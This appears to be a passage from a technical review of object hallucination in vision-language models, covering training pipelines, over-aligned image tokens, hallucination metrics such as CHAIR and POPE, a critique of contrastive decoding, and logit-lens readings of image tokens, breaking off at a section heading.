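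An earlier Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rewrote the web captions to make them fuller, and any object it added that was not in the image became a training target. The developers also discarded mathematics problems that a Qwen3 model could solve without the image. This filter removes examples that reward guessing from text, but the developers describe it only for mathematics.

Wang and colleagues skipped the connector-only stage for InternVL3.5. They started with existing language models, mostly from the Qwen3 series, and updated all parameters together on 116 million samples, or about 250 billion tokens. The ratio of text-only to multimodal data was roughly 1 to 2.5. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on another 56 million samples.

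Their last stage, Cascade reinforcement learning, has an offline and an online half. The offline half uses about 200,000 existing pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same question. Its objective has one term for preferring the better answer, one for rating each answer on its own, and one for reproducing good answers. In the online half the model generates several new answers to each of about 70,000 questions, and each answer *i* with reward *rᵢ* gets an advantage:

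*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the model always or never gets a question right, all its answers earn the same reward, so none has a positive advantage and the model learns nothing from that question. Wang and colleagues therefore selected questions that the model had answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time.

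Reasoning scores rose a lot, but hallucination remained a weak point. The largest InternVL3.5 model averaged 74.1 across 13 general benchmarks, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at 74.0. But on one of those benchmarks, HallusionBench, which tests for illusions and answers that ignore the image, it scored 57.3 and GPT-5 scored 65.2.

Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on text and images together, an approach called early fusion. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) defines early fusion as optimising all modules from the first step, with no frozen stages. Developers also call such models "native", but they use the word inconsistently. In *More Than Seeing* (2026) it means training from scratch, while Wang and colleagues apply it to InternVL3.5, which began from a finished language model. Researchers therefore can't tell from the word "native" alone whether a model was built from a text-only one.

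Alibaba's launch post for Qwen3.5 mentions early fusion, many more visual and text tokens than for Qwen3, and reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks, but it doesn't describe the training stages and leaves further results to a later technical report. A news summary, *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, lists the vision encoder, training data and methods as undisclosed. The released model still has a separate encoder and connector, which *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes as similar to Qwen3-VL's apart from DeepStack. The largest Qwen3.5 scores 71.4 on HallusionBench and the largest Qwen3-VL scores 66.7, but the gain can't be attributed to early fusion because the models also differ in size, data and attention layers.

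### Molmo 2, where the data are public

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training pipeline that outsiders can rerun. The first stage runs for 32,000 steps on a mixture of 60% captioning, 30% pointing at objects and 10% text. It updates all parameters from the start, with separate learning rates for the encoder, the connector and the language model. The model is then fine-tuned on images, videos and text for 30,000 steps, followed by 2,000 steps with longer inputs.

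Clark and colleagues also balance long and short answers. "Yes" is one token and a description may have hundreds, so long answers would dominate a plain sum of losses. For most tasks, they multiply each token's loss by 4/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. A 400-token answer then counts 20 times as much as "Yes", instead of 400 times. Training for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 also uses square-root weighting. If a model hallucinates more in captions than in yes-or-no answers, this weighting is one possible reason.

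The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the training data and, since March 2026, the full codebase. *Molmo 2* (2025) links to both. A researcher can therefore count the mentions of forks in the captions and retrain the model without them. Annotators spoke their descriptions aloud, and a text-only language model then rewrote the transcripts for coherence, so the researcher can also check whether the annotator or the language model introduced a fork that is not in the picture.

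### What researchers can compare

| Model | Text-only parent | Public checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | Vicuna-7B, unchanged inside the model | Finished model | Public datasets |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B, updated in stage 2 | Connector after stage 1; finished model | Public |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B, updated | Finished models with and without long reasoning | Undisclosed |
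| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B, updated | One after each stage | Preference pairs public, most of the rest not |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None published | Before and after post-training | Undisclosed |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Olmo, updated | Finished model, with code for all stages | Public |

A text-only parent model helps show whether the language prior formed before the vision training. The researcher describes the counter in words, asks both models whether there is a fork, and compares the gap between "Yes" and "No". If the parent favors "Yes" just as strongly, the association predates the vision training. Comparing single components takes more care, because each attention head in Qwen3-VL-8B presumably began as a head in Qwen3-8B, but more than two trillion tokens of further training may have changed its function. The researcher should first check that the two heads still produce similar outputs on the same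 text.

With InternVL3.5's checkpoints, a researcher can patch the same attention head after pre-training, after fine-tuning and after each of the two stages of reinforcement learning. If the head starts to favour "Yes" only after fine-tuning, that stage is responsible. But fine-tuning used 56 million samples, and without access to them the researcher can't tell whether the cause was captions of kitchens, answers that tend to agree with the question, or something else.

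### Do image tokens acquire a bias from text?

Training might also distort the image tokens themselves. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that it pushes them too close to the vectors of ordinary words. Attention can only compare image and text vectors that share a coordinate system. They claim that training takes a shortcut to achieve this, giving image tokens a few strong components that reflect the statistics of text and contain nothing about the picture. They call this over-alignment.

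To measure it, they embedded training captions and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading directions were nearly the same for every caption dataset they tried. They then took each image token *v* at each layer of the language model, subtracted the average text vector *m*, and calculated how much of the remainder lay along the text directions *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on:

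alignment = ‖ Σ*ᵢ* ((*v* − *m*) · *kᵢ*) *kᵢ* ‖ / ‖ *v* − *m* ‖

The average was high in the early and middle layers and dropped considerably without the leading directions. Leaving out directions can only lower the score, so only the size of the drop is informative. The high starting value also needs a baseline, since a random vector of 4,096 numbers scores about 0.5 on any 1,024 directions by chance.

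The results of removing the leading directions from the image tokens are more informative. Saini and colleagues did this in two models of about 7 billion parameters, without any retraining:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| POPE score | 82.8 → 83.8 | 87.3 → 88.4 |
| Captions with an invented object | 52.8% → 45.6% | 35.2% → 29.8% |
| Invented objects among those mentioned | 15.8% → 13.0% | 10.4% → 8.2% |
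| Real objects that the captions mention | 77.9% → 75.1% | 67.1% → 67.5% |

LLaVA-1.5's descriptions also included fewer real objects afterwards, so part of its improvement may come from naming fewer objects overall. Qwen2.5-VL's result is more convincing because its descriptions included as many real objects as before. Saini and colleagues also tested photographs of dining tables without the people, cups or bottles that often accompany them. Removing the directions cut the rate at which the model falsely reported these by more than half on average, as one would expect if the directions carry associations from text.

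They also trained linear classifiers to detect 80 kinds of object from the image tokens, and the classifiers did better at every layer after the removal. The removed directions are probably so strong that they interfere with a classifier that has a penalty on large weights, and they might interfere with attention heads in a similar way. Removing the directions can't add information, because a classifier could have learned to ignore them.

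There is fair evidence that these directions contribute to hallucination in finished models, but much weaker evidence that training introduced them, because Saini and colleagues did not compare checkpoints from before and after training. The bias could come from LLaVA's vision encoder, which learned to match images with captions before it was attached to a language model. It could also be a general property of language models, whose activations often have very large values along a few directions whatever the input.

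Their fine-tuning experiment comes closest to a test of training. They trained only the connector on new captioning data, with and without the two leading directions. Leaving the directions out raised scores by 1.65 to 3.5 points on CLAIR, a metric that uses a language model to compare captions with reference captions. A connector can evidently do better without them, but all these runs started from already trained models.

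LLaVA-1.5 would allow a direct test of the claim because its connector starts from random values. A researcher could compute the alignment score before training and after each of the two stages. A rise during the first stage would support the claim, since only the connector changes in that stage. It would also help to remove two equally strong directions unrelated to captions and check whether hallucination falls just as much.

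### Preference training

Developers can also train a model against hallucination, which changes its weights instead of its activations. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers about the same image. For the kitchen counter, the preferred answer *y*⁺ might list a plate, a knife and a kettle, and the rejected answer *y*⁻ a plate, a knife and a fork. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

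−log σ( *β* [ log (π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − log (π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer given the image and the question, π₀ is the same probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases, measured against the same ratio in the starting model. Wang and colleagues use this loss as the preference term in the offline half of their reinforcement learning.

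LLaVA-RLHF was an early vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that it outperformed baselines by 60% on MMHal-Bench, a benchmark that penalises hallucination.

A model trained this way needs no hooks, so it runs in any serving software. But the loss doesn't require the model to use the image more. The model can also lower the loss by avoiding the word "fork" or writing shorter captions. Comparing the model's internals before and after training could show which of these changes occurred. InternVL3.5 allows this comparison because it has public checkpoints from before and after its offline stage, although its preference pairs mainly target reasoning.

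## Measuring hallucination and the baselines an intervention must beat

Like preference training, an intervention on activations can lower hallucination scores just by making the model write less or avoid certain words, such as "fork". To judge an intervention, a researcher has to know what each test counts and how much a trivial change to the model could affect the score.

### Invented objects in captions

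The usual measure for captions is CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It compares the objects that a caption mentions with a list of objects in the image, and it has two forms:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

The list comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs for which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories and wrote reference captions. CHAIR counts an object as present if it appears in either the outlines or the captions, because each alone misses real objects.

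Suppose a model writes four captions that mention 20 objects, and two of the captions contain a total of 3 objects that are not in the images. CHAIRᵢ is 3/20, or 15%, and CHAIRₛ is 2/4, or 50%. If cutting the captions' final sentences removes 2 hallucinated objects and 5 real ones, CHAIRᵢ falls to 1/13, or 7.7%, and CHAIRₛ falls to 1/4, or 25%. Both scores have roughly halved, but the model is the same and its captions now mention 12 real objects instead of 17.

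Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured this effect in four public preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, RLAIF-V, had a lower CHAIRᵢ than the original model (3.4% against 14.4%) but also a lower recall, the share of the real objects that its captions mention (68.4% against 80.5%). Lee then made the original model stop earlier, by adding a constant to the logit of the token that ends a caption, until its recall matched that of each trained version. Early stopping alone reproduced 58 to 86% of the improvement in CHAIRᵢ for three of the four versions, and the fourth had no measurable advantage over the original model stopped early. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's CHAIRᵢ was still 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower, so saying less explains only part of its improvement.

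CHAIR also misses some errors. Its categories include forks and knives but not kettles, so inventing a kettle doesn't affect the score. Calling a blue kettle red or putting a knife in the wrong place doesn't affect it either. Repetition can also lower the score, because CHAIRᵢ counts every mention. A caption with one invented fork among five object mentions scores 20%, but if it then correctly mentions a knife five more times, it scores 10%. Such repetition is common. In Lee's COCO captions, 57 to 65% of object mentions repeated a category that the caption had already named.

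AMBER, a benchmark from 2023, scores captions of 1,004 images with its own version of CHAIR and with Cover, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. In Lee's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 7.5% on hallucination and 51.8% on Cover, so its captions leave out almost half of the annotated objects. AMBER also has yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations, but its caption scores, like CHAIR's, only match nouns against a list, so they don't catch a wrong colour.

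HaloQuest, which Google researchers released in 2024, uses open questions instead. Some have a false premise, such as "What is the fork made of?" when the image shows a counter with no fork. Others ask about information missing from the image or details that are hard to see. These questions test whether a model will contradict the user, which captions seldom require. But another language model has to grade the answers, and its mistakes affect the score. A low score also doesn't distinguish poor vision from a habit of going along with the question.

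### Yes-or-no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE because CHAIR scores changed with the wording of the prompt and were better for short captions. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?", half of which name an object that is present. Its three splits differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random split draws them from all categories, and the popular split uses the most frequent categories in the dataset. The adversarial split, usually the hardest, uses objects that often occur together with those in the image, such as a fork where there is a knife.

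Each split has 500 images, with six questions per image. Versions for three image collections bring the total to 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

POPE's main weakness is that accuracy gives equal weight to hallucinations and misses. Take a test with 50 present and 50 absent objects, and an intervention that makes the model say "Yes" more often:

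| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the 50 present objects | 35 | 45 |
| "Yes" to the 50 absent objects | 2 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 89% |
| Precision (share of "Yes" answers that are right) | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 80.5% | 89.1% |

Accuracy and F1 both rise by at least six points while hallucinations triple. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will conclude that the intervention reduced hallucination.

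Real models often start with far more misses than hallucinations. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports an accuracy of 84.07% and a precision of 99.71% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a random split with greedy decoding. For 3,000 questions, that means 475 misses and 3 hallucinations. Removing every hallucination would add only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, while making the model say "Yes" more freely could add far more.

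POPE also does not detect objects the model invents unprompted, and it covers only whether objects are present. *H-POPE* (2024) extends the same format to attributes.

Reading a model's answer from the wrong tokens can distort its score. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several tokens for "yes" and "no", with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that one scoring method compares the logits of the lower-case forms without a space, which the model never generated in 9,000 questions. This method gives an F1 of 76.1% on the adversarial split, while including the forms that the model does generate gives 82.2% for the same run. The 6.1-point difference is larger than the adversarial gains in five of the six papers they surveyed, though none of those papers states how it read the answers. Patching studies that measure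 the gap between "Yes" and "No" can make the same mistake, so they should first check which tokens the model outputs.

### Prompts that call for imagination

CHAIR assumes that a model should mention only what it sees. If the user asks for a story about the kitchen counter, the story may well include a dog, and CHAIR counts the dog as a hallucination. Long, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *VOPE*, instead ask the model afterwards whether each object it mentioned is in the image. They report two error rates:

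Hal-D = affirmed objects that are absent / all affirmed objects

Hal-I = denied objects that are present / all denied objects

The evaluation covered eight models on 5,000 COCO images, with prompts for captions, reasoning beyond the image, and stories. CHAIRᵢ and Hal-D were similar for captions, but CHAIRᵢ was much higher for stories because it counted legitimate invention as hallucination. Qwen2.5-VL did best on Hal-D for stories, at 7.3%, but worst on Hal-I, because 35.8% of the objects it labeled as its own invention were actually in the image.

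Long and colleagues call both errors hallucinations, but denying a visible knife is a miss. Hal-I also depends heavily on how much the model invents, since correctly denied inventions make up most of the denominator. The finding still matters because a model that is accurate about the objects it affirms can be poor at distinguishing objects it invented from objects in the image.

### Contrastive decoding

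Contrastive decoding is a popular family of methods against hallucination, and the debate about it shows how easily these scores mislead. It changes the logits and, in its basic form, needs no access to activations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, give the general formula. For each candidate token, with *z* as its logit for the normal input and *z*′ as its logit for a deliberately spoiled input, the new logit is:

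*z*ᶜᵈ = *z* + *α*(*z* − *z*′) = (1 + *α*)*z* − *α**z*′

The constant *α* sets the strength of the subtraction and is usually 1. The idea is that a model with a spoiled input falls back on its language prior, so subtracting *z*′ should remove the prior's contribution and leave what the image supports.

Three variants differ in how they corrupt the input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) instead puts a misleading instruction before the question. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that received the least attention in the early layers. SID therefore needs access to the model's internals, while VCD and ICD need only the logits.

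For the question about the fork, let *m* be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and *m*′ the same gap for the spoiled input. The formula gives:

*m*ᶜᵈ = *m* + *α*(*m* − *m*′)

The method works only if degrading the input makes the model favor the wrong answer more strongly. Suppose *m* = 2, so the model wrongly says "Yes", and *α* = 1. If noise strengthens the model's bias toward a fork and raises *m*′ to 5, the new gap is −1 and the answer changes to "No". But if the model detects less in the noisy photograph and becomes less likely to answer "Yes" to any question, *m*′ might fall to −1. The new gap is then 5, and the hallucination is stronger than before.

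All three variants also use a plausibility constraint, which stops the subtraction from promoting absurd tokens. With *p* as the probability for the normal input, it keeps a token *w* only if:

*p*(*w*) ≥ *β* × (probability of the most likely token)

A common value for *β* is 0.1. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns 8.8% to "Yes" and 91.2% to "No", and the right answer is "No". Random sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint sets the threshold at 9.12%, a tenth of the top probability. This excludes "Yes", so the model always answers "No", as it would with greedy decoding, and accuracy improves without any contrast.

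### One-sided shifts towards "Yes"

Yin and colleagues separated the effect of VCD's contrast from that of its constraint. Using greedy decoding throughout, they found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's random COCO split from 87.1% to 88.6%, and its share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. Half of the correct answers are "Yes", so the model had been saying "No" too often and the shift helped. On POPE's adversarial split for GQA, another image collection, the model already said "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

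With VCD's noisy photographs from the random COCO split, the model answered "Yes" only 28.2% of the time because it could no longer detect the objects. Subtracting the logits from these noisy inputs therefore pushed the final answers towards "Yes".

Two crude methods did about as well as VCD. Adding a request to answer "Yes" if possible to the prompt raised accuracy on the random COCO split to 87.6%. Changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close raised it to 89.6%, which is better than VCD.

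The constraint accounted for much of the remaining gain when the model sampled its answers. On the adversarial GQA split, sampling alone scored 75.1%, sampling with the constraint 76.3%, and full VCD 76.4%. On the random GQA split, the constraint accounted for only 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain, and a shift towards "Yes" may explain the rest.

### The correction inside the model

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked for the reason inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran 9,000 POPE questions with normal and corrupted inputs, used the logit lens to measure the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits after every layer, and trained linear classifiers (probes) on the residual stream.

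A probe at layer 8 predicted whether the object was in the image with an AUC of 0.958. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. By layer 12, another probe predicted which questions about absent objects the model would get wrong, with an AUC of 0.970. For the hallucinated answers, VCD's correction, *m* − *m*′, averaged 0.19 over layers 0 to 12. It peaked at 17.9 at layer 19, and later layers reduced it to 3.3.

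The late peak is weak evidence on its own. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that a contribution from layer 19 still reaches the output, so a late arrival does not imply a lack of information. The logit lens is also unreliable in the middle of a network, which makes the value of 17.9 hard to interpret.

Their measurements at the output are more convincing. They took all the questions that the model answered with "Yes" and tested whether the correction pushed the wrong answers towards "No" more than the right ones:

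| Method | AUC for separating wrong from right | Mean shift, wrong "Yes" | Mean shift, right "Yes" | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9% |

Greedy decoding without contrast scored 85.5%. VCD moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "Yes", and its AUC was indistinguishable from chance. ICD's shifts were tiny compared with a typical gap of about 3, because it leaves the photograph intact in both runs and information about the object mostly cancels in the subtraction.

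The test could have detected a useful correction, since an artificial one that Bendre and colleagues built from their probe's estimate of whether the object was present had an AUC of 0.89. They also tried replacing the correction with a constant. Adding 0.84 to the gap for all 9,000 questions gave an accuracy of 86.9%, higher than any of the three methods. They chose the constant on the test questions, but this inflates the accuracy only slightly because they fitted a single number to 9,000 questions.

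SID performed better than Bendre and colleagues conclude. It raised "Yes" twice as much for right answers as for wrong ones, and its shift separated the two with an AUC of 0.691, well above chance. Only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations, and with such unequal groups, an AUC of 0.69 means that hallucination explains only about 3% of the variation in the shift, if the shifts are roughly normally distributed. Bendre and colleagues discount the result because the figure they found was below 3%, but that is close to what this AUC implies. SID's correction contains some information about the image, mixed with a larger general push towards "Yes".

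For captions, Bendre and colleagues compared the contrast with its constraint alone, with greedy decoding, and with random noise. In the noise condition they replaced VCD's correction with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. All rows but the last use sampling:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 17.3% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 17.4% |
| SID | 51.8% | 15.0% |
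| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 16.3% |
| Constraint with noise in place of VCD's correction | 51.4% | 14.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 13.9% |

No contrastive method matched greedy decoding, and the same held for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Small random changes to the logits should barely change the results of sampling with the constraint alone, so the advantage of noise over the constraint is probably due to variation between runs or a difference in set-up. The noise result shows that VCD's correction is no better than noise, but not that noise reduces hallucination.

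Bendre and colleagues also counted how often the correction raised the logits of hallucinated objects in the captions. VCD did so for 66.5% of them, but this count is biased because raising a word's logit makes it more likely to appear in the caption. Their wider count covers the ten leading candidates at each step and avoids most of this bias. In that count, VCD raised the logits of 53.3% of real objects and 49.7% of hallucinated ones, which is close to no effect. SID raised them for 58.7% of real objects and 38.8% of hallucinated ones, and a working method should favor real objects in this way.

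### A partial defence

The closest thing to a defence comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*. They agree that the usual scores are misleading and measure the correction directly. Their test shows LLaVA-1.5-7B 2,000 images and asks which of five objects is present. For a real object *g* and an absent one *h*, they compute how much the contrast widens the gap between them:

margin change = (*z*₉ − *z*ₕ) − (*z*′₉ − *z*′ₕ)

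where *z*₉ and *z*ₕ are the logits of *g* and *h*. VCD's change favoured the real object on only 41.6% of the questions, SID's on 74.7% and ICD's on 93.6%. AvisC, a method that also alters the image information in the second run based on attention, reached 98.3%. Accuracy was 71.1% without contrast, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC.

So VCD fails in this test too, while the other methods appear to work. But the model sampled its answers, so a method can have a high rate of favourable changes, and a higher accuracy, only because it makes sampling less random. Suppose the spoiled run gives the two objects equal logits. The margin change then equals the original gap, so it is positive whenever the model already scores the real object higher. If that gap is 1, sampling between the two objects picks the real one 73% of the time. Contrast with *α* = 1 doubles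 the gap and raises this to 88%. Greedy decoding would have picked the real object every time, even without contrast.

Chen and colleagues find differences that sharper sampling alone wouldn't produce. Tripling *α* raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2% but lowered SID's to 77.2%, because SID's errors increased along with its corrections. ICD, which helped elsewhere, lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%. A greedy baseline on the same questions would show how much of AvisC's gain is not due to sharper sampling.

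Other work suggests that contrastive decoding can sometimes beat greedy decoding. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares four methods with greedy decoding on the model Audio Flamingo 3, using significance tests. The best method raised the average on one benchmark from 74.2% to 76.8%, but on another, none of the four improved on the greedy average of 75.0%.

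*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contrast but addresses a side effect of VCD, which is that models rarely abstain. Across nine models, standard VCD abstained in only 3 of 21,816 answers about dishes of food, though many of the dishes were beyond the models' ability. Telling the model that it may abstain helps little if both runs receive the instruction, because the spoiled run often responds to it more strongly and the subtraction then removes the effect. Zhang and colleagues compute the contrast without the instruction and add it to a normal run with the instruction. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, this beat every standard method compared for all nine models. Most of those methods did not receive the instruction, so greedy decoding with the same instruction is the fairer baseline.

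The evidence against VCD is strong. SID and AvisC may have a modest effect, which comparisons under greedy decoding on current models could confirm or rule out.

### Controls for white-box interventions

Interventions on activations can fail in the same ways, because they too end up changing logits. Each rival explanation calls for its own control.

The unmodified model should use greedy decoding, with the same prompt and length limit as the modified one. If the method only makes sense with sampling, the researcher should also test any filter, such as the plausibility constraint, by itself.

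Baseline captions should convey as much as the modified model's captions. Matching the number of words is common but may not ensure this. In Lee's study, it reproduced at most 24% of the improvement, because the trained models wrote long captions that kept returning to the same few objects. Matching recall is better, and it takes little compute with greedy decoding. Adding a constant *b* to the logit of the end token cuts the caption at the first step where that logit comes within *b* of the best alternative, and the text before the cut stays the same. One run therefore gives the shortened captions for every positive *b*. This control is particularly important for steering methods, because some of them shorten captions. Style can also affect hallucination scores. Chen and colleagues found that CHAIRₛ rose from 20.0% to 31.7% when they added descriptive words, but no objects, to the start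 of a caption and kept the continuation the same length.

An intervention on selected components or directions needs a comparison with random ones of equal size. If a researcher switches off ten attention heads, the control is to switch off ten random heads with similarly large outputs from the same layers. With 20 random sets, the chance that the selected heads beat all of them by luck is 1 in 21, or about 5%. For a steering vector, a random direction of the same length may be too easy to beat. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/64, so the random vector barely affects the gap between "Yes" and "No". A harder control is the difference between the average activations for two unrelated groups of photographs, such as beaches and streets, scaled to the same length.

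On yes-or-no tests, an intervention should be compared with a constant shift, as in Bendre and colleagues' experiment. The researcher adds the same number to every gap, chooses the number that gives the best accuracy, and checks whether the intervention does better. The researcher can also rank all questions by the gap and compute the AUC for present against absent objects. A constant cannot change the ranking, so a higher AUC means that the intervention separates present from absent objects better. The share of "Yes" answers is useful to report but insufficient, because a well-chosen constant would also improve the balance between "Yes" and "No". *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), for example, reports that its method brings this share closer to balance than greedy decoding and raises accuracy by up to 10.2%. Only a direct comparison would show how much of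 that accuracy gain a constant shift could also produce.

Researchers should choose the layer, heads and strength using different images from those in the final test. POPE's random and adversarial splits share the same 500 images within a collection, so tuning on one and testing on the other reuses the test images. Researchers should instead divide the images, keeping all questions about an image on the same side. They should also report error bars for small gains. At 85% accuracy, 3,000 independent questions give a margin of error of about 1.3 points, and four of the six papers in Jayakumar and Thilak's survey report adversarial gains between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Comparing two methods' answers question by question can detect smaller differences.

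Finally, an intervention should preserve the model's other abilities. Yin and colleagues found that VCD with greedy decoding lowered the perception score on MME, a broad test of visual ability, from 1,475 to 1,390. Stories are another useful check. Long and colleagues found that VCD reduced LLaVA-1.5's Hal-D for stories from 19.6% to 17.7% but increased Hal-I from 13.6% to 19.1%. Given their figures for how many objects the model denied, visible but denied objects rose from about 1.1% to 2.2% of all objects mentioned. With VTI, a steering method, Hal-I for captions more than doubled, from 17.0% to 38.9%, but by the same calculation, visible but denied objects stayed at about 1.2% of all objects mentioned. VTI had mainly reduced the number of absent objects that the model mentioned and then correctly denied, which made Hal-I's denominator smaller.

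## Reading what image tokens represent inside the model

An intervention can make a model rely more on the image only if the image tokens contain the right information. In the photograph of the kitchen counter, the vector for the patch showing the knife has no label such as "knife" or "fork", but researchers have several ways to translate such a vector into words or test whether it represents a particular object.

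### The logit lens on an image token

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the output layer to intermediate activations, in 2020 for text-only models. To use it on an image token, a researcher records the residual stream *hₗ* at that position after layer *l* and applies the final normalisation, as the model does before a real prediction. Multiplying the result by the output matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, gives the scores:

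*zₗ* = *W* · Norm(*hₗ*)

If "knife" scores highest at an image position covering the knife, the vector there points roughly in the direction that would make the model output "knife".

Studies differ on whether to include the normalisation. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which covers text-only models, includes it, while the formulas in several studies of image tokens leave it out. In LLaVA-1.5 the normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. The division only changes how concentrated the probabilities are, but the constants can also change the order of the words, so readings with and without normalisation are not comparable. A simple check is to apply the lens after the last layer at the last position of the prompt, where it should reproduce the model's actual logits. The last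 activation that the Transformers library returns is usually normalised already, and it is easy to normalise it again by mistake.

LLaVA is trained to predict only the text of the answer, so its training never directly teaches it to map image tokens to words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls it surprising that the lens works on images.

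One advantage of reading image tokens rather than text tokens is that they usually come before the question and cannot attend to it, so asking about a fork cannot put "fork" into the reading (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, *Encoded but Unused*, 2026). Text placed before the image can still affect the reading. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a classifier could tell from the image tokens which object a task description referred to when the description came first, but it stayed at chance with control prompts. Researchers should therefore keep any text before the image fixed.

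### Internal confidence

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, turned the lens into a single score for each object. The internal confidence of an object *o* is the highest probability that its word reaches at any image token *i* and any layer *l*:

*c*(*o*) = max*ₗ,ᵢ* softmax(*W* *hₗ,ᵢ*)*ₒ*

If the word consists of several tokens, they take the highest probability among those tokens.

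They first computed this score for all 80 COCO categories on 5,000 photographs, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Objects in the photograph tended to score higher than absent ones. A second test, on another 5,000 photographs, was harder because it included only objects that the model had mentioned in its own caption, so every absent object was a hallucination. The baseline was the probability with which the model had generated the word:

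| AUC for real against hallucinated objects | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the generated word | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Internal confidence | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The baseline was easy to beat because it was no better than chance. At LLaVA's 0.68, a hallucinated object outscores a real one about a third of the time. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later compared detectors and found that internal confidence did somewhat better, with an average AUC of 0.76 over six models.

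In an example from Jiang and colleagues, InstructBLIP described a photograph of a kitchen sink and added a spoon, a fork and a knife. The internal confidence was 97% for the sink, 5% for the spoon, 0.3% for the knife and 0.07% for the fork. Jiang and colleagues use a threshold of 20% for this model, so all three utensils count as hallucinations. They also use this method to choose which objects to erase from the image tokens by projection.

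Taking a word's maximum score over layers at each image position gives a map of where in the image the word scores highest. Jiang and colleagues tested such maps from LLaVA by using them to separate the main object from the background in ImageNet photographs. The maps classified 76.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3% for maps of LLaVA's attention. A method that uses only the vision encoder reached 75.6%, so the language model seems to preserve information about where objects are without adding much to it.

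The readings are much better for some words than for others. Jiang and colleagues checked how often an object's name was among the top three predictions for a patch that showed it. The average rate was 33%, but the rate was 92% for toilets, 41% for forks, 24% for knives and 0.5% for people. They attribute the low rate for people to patches yielding more specific words, such as "skier" or "doctor". A low score for "person" is therefore poor evidence that the photograph contains no people, and using a single threshold for all objects will cause systematic errors for some of them.

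### Removing the tokens over an object

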